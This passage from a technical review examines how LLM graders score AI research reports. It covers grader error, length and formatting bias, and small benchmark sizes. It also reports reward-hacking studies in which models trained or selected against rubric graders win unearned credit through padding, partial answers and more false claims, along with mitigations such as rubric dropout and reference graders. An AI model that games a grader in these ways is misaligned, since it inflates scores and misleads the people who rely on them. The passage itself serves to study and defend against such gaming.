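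The type of criterion also helps explain why Luan and colleagues' graders did so well. Models wrote the criteria from the reports, so a reader can probably check many of them against the text. Luan and colleagues used newer graders than Sharma and colleagues did, and compared them with the average agreement between two people instead of the best human agreement. The two studies also used different measures, so a macro F1 of 0.74 does not mean better agreement than a kappa of 0.69. A grader that is right on 75% of both met and unmet criteria, when 60% are met, has a macro F1 of 0.74 but a kappa of only 0.49.

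### What grading errors do to a measured gain

Suppose that a grader recognizes 80% of the criteria a report meets and 80% of those it doesn't meet. It then wrongly gives credit for the other 20% of unmet criteria. If *q* is the share of criteria that the report really meets and all have equal weight, its average score is:

measured score = 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*

If a report's true score rises from 50% to 60%, its measured score rises from 50% to 56%, so a gain of 10 points shows as 6. With the 75% accurate grader, which roughly matches Sharma and colleagues' F1 figures, the same gain would show as 5. Graders may understate the gain by less than this, because some of the disagreements between grader and human judges in their study must have been the humans' mistakes.

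A constant error rate, like the RACE formula, makes gains look smaller without making them level off sooner. To flatten a curve, the errors have to change as the reports change, and longer reports could cause this in either direction:

- An extra round of writing adds length but no substance, so the report still meets 60% of its criteria. The additional text leads the grader to credit 30% of unmet criteria instead of 20%. The score rises from 56% to 60%.
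- An extra round improves the report from 60% to 70%, but the relevant passages are now harder to find. The grader recognizes only 70% of met criteria instead of 80%. The score falls from 56% to 55%.

The second case could produce a plateau like the one in AgentCPM-Report, where the later reports had about 64 sections. Comparing the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on the short and long reports would show whether its error rates differ between them.

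### How much can 100 tasks show?

Random grading errors partly average out across criteria. If a grader judges 26 equally weighted criteria with 80% accuracy and its errors are independent, those errors would give one report's score a standard deviation of about 8 points. They would give the difference between two reports' scores on the same task a standard deviation of about 11 points.

The benefit of extra compute also varies from task to task. If that variation adds another 10 points of standard deviation, the total is about 15. Over 100 tasks, the standard error of the average gain is:

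15 / √100 = 1.5 points

The 95% confidence interval is then about 3 points either side of the measured gain. A true gain of 3 points would show as 1.8 with this grader, and a test of this size would fail to detect it nearly four times out of five. Halving the interval would take about 400 tasks.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment on ResearchRubrics, going from four to eight runs added less than three points with each model. If the assumptions above are roughly right, none of these gains is clearly different from zero. The test also couldn't rule out a further gain of a few points, so the results are weak evidence that report quality had stopped rising.

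### Criteria that describe a fault

The negative criteria in ResearchRubrics are a source of grading errors. They describe faults, so a verdict of "satisfied" means that the report has the fault and should lose points, but a grader can easily mistake it for praise. This may be why Lee and colleagues had to clarify the original grading prompt, which an earlier paper had also found unreliable on these criteria.

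The three social media criteria from the beginning of this reference, weighted +5, +3 and −4, show how much this could matter. A report that names five domains, covers regulation and avoids uncited generalities should score 8 out of 8. If the grader marks the negative criterion "satisfied" to show approval, the score drops to 4. A report that meets the first two criteria but contains uncited generalities would score 8 if the grader marked the negative criterion "not satisfied" to show disapproval, so removing the generalities could halve the score.

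Longer reports have more room for unsupported claims and digressions, so grader mistakes on negative criteria could especially affect comparisons between compute budgets. Lee and colleagues used the corrected prompt at every number of runs, so their own comparison is fair, but their scores are not directly comparable with scores from the original prompt.

### Do graders prefer longer text?

Longer reports tend to score higher on ResearchRubrics. Among reports by the same product, Sharma and colleagues found correlations between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, so length accounts for only 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. The relationship also appears in individual criteria. The researchers say that only an experiment that changes length while holding the information constant could show whether longer reports score higher because they cover the topic better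 or because the grader favors length.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran such an experiment on short answers. He gave five models 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The length score below is the share of pairs where the model preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. The formatting score is the same calculation for Markdown (such as headings and bullet points) versus plain prose, using answers with identical content.

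| Grader | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The Llama and Gemini models clearly favoured longer answers. Claude leaned towards shorter ones, but only by a net six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. When Soumik instead cut answers short, so that the longer version was more complete, all five models chose it at least 88% of the time.

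The preference for formatting was mostly stronger. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. An agent that writes more headings and lists as its report grows could benefit from both preferences.

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both FS-Researcher and AgentCPM-Report, whose reports grew longer with more compute, so its preference for longer answers could account for some of their gains. That preference may not carry over, though, because grading a report against written criteria is a different task from choosing between two short answers. Regrading the same reports with a model that does not favour length would be an easy way to check.

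### Gemini's reports come first and last

Gemini's research agent writes longer reports than OpenAI's, and Perplexity's are much shorter than either. Three benchmarks rank the products in that order, but *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* puts Gemini last:

| Score | Gemini | OpenAI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics, with partial credit | 67.7% | 66.4% | 56.6% |
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | 52.5 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
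| FinResearchBench II | 53.3% | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Overall quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.93 | 3.28 | 3.07 |

The RACE scores come from *A Tale of Two Graphs*, where Gemini also leads the other commercial agents. The benchmarks differ in their queries, report dates and grading methods, so the reversal may not be due to the grader alone.

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, GPT-4o scored 100 reports from each of four products. Gemini's reports averaged more than 9,000 tokens and received the lowest overall score, even though they ranked first for clarity and second for both comprehensiveness and insight. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may be biased against much longer reports. Soumik found almost no length bias in GPT-4o, which is evidence against this explanation, but the answers in his study were far shorter than these reports.

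The grader's tuning may have contributed. The researchers adjusted its instructions until its scores came close to those of three experts on 120 reports, all written by Qwen. On the main set of queries, Qwen's reports averaged about 5,500 tokens and varied little in length, so the tuning probably involved few reports as long as Gemini's. Qwen also came first overall, and some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

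After tuning, the grader's quality scores still differed from the experts' average by 0.72 points on the five-point scale, a larger difference than the 0.61 points separating Qwen and Gemini. Averaging over 100 reports would remove much of the random error, but not a bias against one product's style.

Gemini's low score could also be right. Its reports were the least coherent and most repetitive of the four, and a reader might reasonably care more about that than about coverage. In that case, the reports' length would have helped their coverage but made them worse overall. Expert scores for the same reports would help decide between this explanation and grader bias.

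Even the same benchmark can give different margins between the same two systems. In the RACE scores that *FS-Researcher* lists, Gemini leads OpenAI by 3.3 points. When *A Tale of Two Graphs* regraded the benchmark's stored reports, the lead was 5.9 points. If both papers used the same reports, changing the grader alone added 2.6 points to the lead, more than FS-Researcher gained from seven extra rounds of gathering.

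Rankings depend less on the choice of grader when the products' scores are far apart. Luan and colleagues removed each of their three graders in turn, and the only change was that ChatGPT and Qwen, whose scores were almost identical, swapped places. The scores of their ten products were up to 36 points apart. The same agent's scores at two compute budgets usually differ by only a few points, so the choice of grader could still change how budgets rank.

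## What happens when a system is optimized for the grader's score

Grading mistakes do more harm when a system searches for high scores, because the search also favors some outputs that score highly only because the grader overrates them. This effect is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. AgentCPM-Report learned, partly through reinforcement learning, when to stop expanding its reports.

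These experiments used compute to train a model, not to answer a query, so they do not show how test-time compute affects reports. But a system that writes several reports and keeps the highest-scoring one is also optimizing for the score, and it runs some of the same risks.

### One grader for training and three for checking

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One grader scored the answers during training. A panel of three reference graders (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored answers from different stages of training, but the model never learned from the panel's scores. The answers were at most 2,000 tokens long, much shorter than research reports.

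The training grader and the panel applied the same criteria, weights and instructions to the same answers, so any gap between their scores must come from different verdicts on those criteria. The gap cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric, because the flaw would affect both scores. The panel's verdict also requires all three models to agree, which may make it stricter than a single grader from the start. The growth of the gap is therefore more informative than its size.

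The researchers compared two training graders. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three reference graders rejected:

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
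| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On medical questions, the panel's score rose from 25% to 38% by step 250 and was still 36% at step 450, so the model kept most of its gain. The training grader's score rose much more, and a large part of that rise did not appear in the panel's score.

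The share of rejected credits can rise without the grader making more mistakes. Suppose that between two early checks the model learns to meet 90 more criteria and the grader wrongly credits 60 others. Then 40% of the new credits are wrong. If between two later checks the model learns to meet only 30 more and the grader wrongly credits another 60, the share rises to 67%.

A separate test gives better evidence that the extra training did harm. GPT-4.1 graded the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' rubrics:

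| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the model trained with the weaker grader lost about a fifth of its earlier gain. (This figure comes from the paper's table; the text gives a quarter.) Each configuration had only one training run.

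The two training graders differed surprisingly little when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.75 to 0.76, and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.80. The panel members had 0.79 to 0.81, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the credits they rejected in runs trained with that grader may have been correct. The graders that Sharma and colleagues tested on ResearchRubrics had scores closer to GPT-4o-mini's, although the criteria and the human judges were different.

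The grader wrongly gave credit in three situations, each about equally common. Sometimes the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by explaining two items when three were required. Sometimes the answer never stated what it was credited for, such as the reason for a recommendation. And sometimes a passage was on the right topic but did not make the specific point. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. A longer report touches on more topics, so it probably gives a grader more chances to make the third kind of mistake.

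### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Even a perfect grader can reward the wrong things if the rubric leaves out something that readers care about. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger grader and had the three reference models compare its answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 questions. The trained model won 373 of them with the rubric but only 77 without it. (The percentages in the paper's text do not match these counts, but they point the same way.)

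Without the rubric, the graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, met more of the criteria for what to include, and made more false claims. Answers that met more of these criteria contained more errors because they made more claims in total, and the proportion of false claims was no higher.

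The comparison without the rubric was not neutral, though, because the graders had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The criteria of conciseness and relevance also count against long answers. No people judged the answers. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the graders preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions with a clear winner. The loss of quality is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the rubric and on how much a reader minds length.

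Mahmoud and colleagues also put the rubric in the untrained model's instructions, which raised its panel score on medical questions from 25% to 75%, far above anything that training achieved. Many criteria contain the fact they require, so the model may not have been able to supply those facts without the rubric. But rubric scores are low partly because the model isn't told which points the rubric covers, and extra searching would not fully solve that problem.

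### Hiding some of the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by hiding part of them. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria, always leaving at least three, and scored all 16 of the model's answers on the rest. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized" then earns credit for it only some of the time.

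Randomly hiding criteria adds the most noise to an answer's reward when its advantage comes from a single criterion. Suppose one answer beats the average by 4 points on one criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the variance of the lead is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A model should therefore learn broad improvements more reliably than narrow tricks. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established result.

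They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, they checked the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The tests were HealthBench-Hard and 368 questions from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, and their rubrics did not appear in training. The researchers tracked the reference grader's score, its gap from the training grader's score, and the "overclaim", which is the share of criteria that the training grader credited and the reference grader rejected. They also tracked scores on the training questions to check that dropout was not just slowing down learning. These are the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

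| Test | Criteria hidden | Highest reference score | Average, steps 400–600 | Overclaim, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the reference score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 points when dropout hid half of the criteria. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have worked much better than continuing with dropout, although finding the peak requires a reference grader. Dropout had almost no effect on the 8B model's scores on the training questions.

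Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. The exception is the 4B model on HealthBench-Hard, where two runs with half of the criteria hidden averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Since runs of the same setup can differ by about three points, the two-point gain on HealthBench-Hard could be due to chance. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance.

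Yang and colleagues also tried hiding similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate of a hidden criterion could not keep rewarding the same trick. This method scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons. The largest gain was in the setting with repeats, where the other pair of runs showed a loss of 1.1 points.

### Choosing the best of N reports

Choosing among finished answers can exploit a grader too. Researchers had often seen heavy optimization against a grader backfire before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the effect grows. They used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. A small model then chose the best of *n* answers, and the large model scored the winner. As *n* increased, the large model's score rose at first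 and later fell. The curve fitted this formula:

true gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the constants α and β depend on the grader. Because *d* grows slowly with the number of answers, it is 1.1 when choosing among eight and about 3.2 when choosing among 60,000, the largest number tested. A system that chooses among eight reports is therefore applying fairly weak selection.

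Even gentle selection favours reports that the grader overrates. Suppose that an agent's reports on one query have a true quality that averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8. The grader's errors average 0, have a standard deviation of 6 and are independent of quality. If both are normally distributed, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10. The expected share of a report's measured lead that comes from its true quality is:

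8² / (8² + 6²) = 0.64

The other 36% is error in the report's favour. Keeping the report with the highest score then gives these averages:

| Number of reports | Measured score | True quality | Error | True quality if 2% of reports are padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 53.6 | 2.0 | 53.1 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 55.3 |
| 8 | 64.2 | 59.1 | 5.1 | 56.3 |
| 16 | 67.7 | 61.3 | 6.4 | 55.4 |
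| 64 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 8.4 | 46.9 |

Choosing among eight reports raises true quality by 9.1 points but the grader's score by 14.2. A less accurate grader would also require more compute for the same true gain. If its errors had a standard deviation of 12, choosing among 32 reports would raise true quality about as much as choosing among eight does here.

True quality keeps rising in the third column, and Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors cannot make it fall. It falls only if the grader is especially wrong about some of the highest-scoring outputs. In the last column, 2% of the reports are so padded that their true quality is 40, but the grader gives them 90. A set of eight reports has a 15% chance of including at least one padded report, and a set of 64 has a 73% chance. When a set includes one, the grader almost always picks it. The numbers are invented,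 but the grader's known bias toward length and formatting could produce errors like these.

A grader's score may still be a better way to choose among reports than an agent's stated confidence, which was nearly useless for them. But, as with pass@8, using the same scores to choose a report and to evaluate it overstates the gain. Scoring the chosen report again with a second grader, whose errors are independent of the first's, would remove this bias.

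### Retrying until a checker accepts

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that keep trying until a checker accepts an answer. Models wrote short programs until one passed a set of tests, and the researchers then tested the accepted programs more thoroughly. Some failed, and extra attempts cannot solve this problem.

For example, suppose that a model writes a correct program 20% of the time and that a tenth of its wrong programs pass the first tests. However many attempts it makes, the share of accepted programs that are correct is:

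0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 71%

A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt would do better. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong program that was accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free compute. The problems that took many attempts tended to be hard ones, for which a wrong program was more likely to be accepted.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds to both results by studying graders trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The largest possible true gain grew roughly with √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of pairs and *K* measures how strongly the system selects for the grader's score (for the best of *n*, *K* is *d*² in Gao and colleagues' formula). Beyond a certain point, stronger selection adds nothing unless the grader is trained on more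 pairs, and doubling the maximum gain then means raising *M* to the fourth power. This result applies less directly to a general-purpose model that grades with a rubric.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that stronger models' wrong outputs pass a fixed check more often. Stroebl and colleagues found that more of the accepted programs were wrong when they came from weaker models. Both can be true because stronger models make fewer mistakes overall. According to the 2026 paper, adding model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges miss the same errors.

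### Gains that other graders confirm

Optimizing for a rubric can still produce better answers. On HealthBench, both of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical models scored well above the untrained model, including the one trained with the weaker grader. Training with a stronger grader also reduced the drop in overall quality, as judged without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

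Better rubrics help too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch it. For a question about the capital of France, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia. The researchers trained three models on general requests, with either the original or the repaired rubrics. GPT-4.1 then judged the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark, with a correction for length:

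| Model | Win rate before training | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

All three models improved with either kind of rubric, and the length correction makes it unlikely that this came just from writing more. But the final grader may not have been fully independent. GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against the rubrics, and if it also supplied the training scores, the two graders could share some biases.

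Checking against a stronger reference grader need not require much extra grading. Training needs a score for every answer, but the reference grader can score just an occasional sample to show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no reference grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model was to produce those answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

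With parallel runs, a cheaper grader can choose the best report, and a reference grader can then score only that one. At the 20-to-1 price ratio in the dropout experiments, grading eight reports with the cheaper grader and the winner again with the reference grader would cost about a sixth as much as using the reference grader on all eight. This would show how much of the gain is real, but the cheaper grader would still choose the report.
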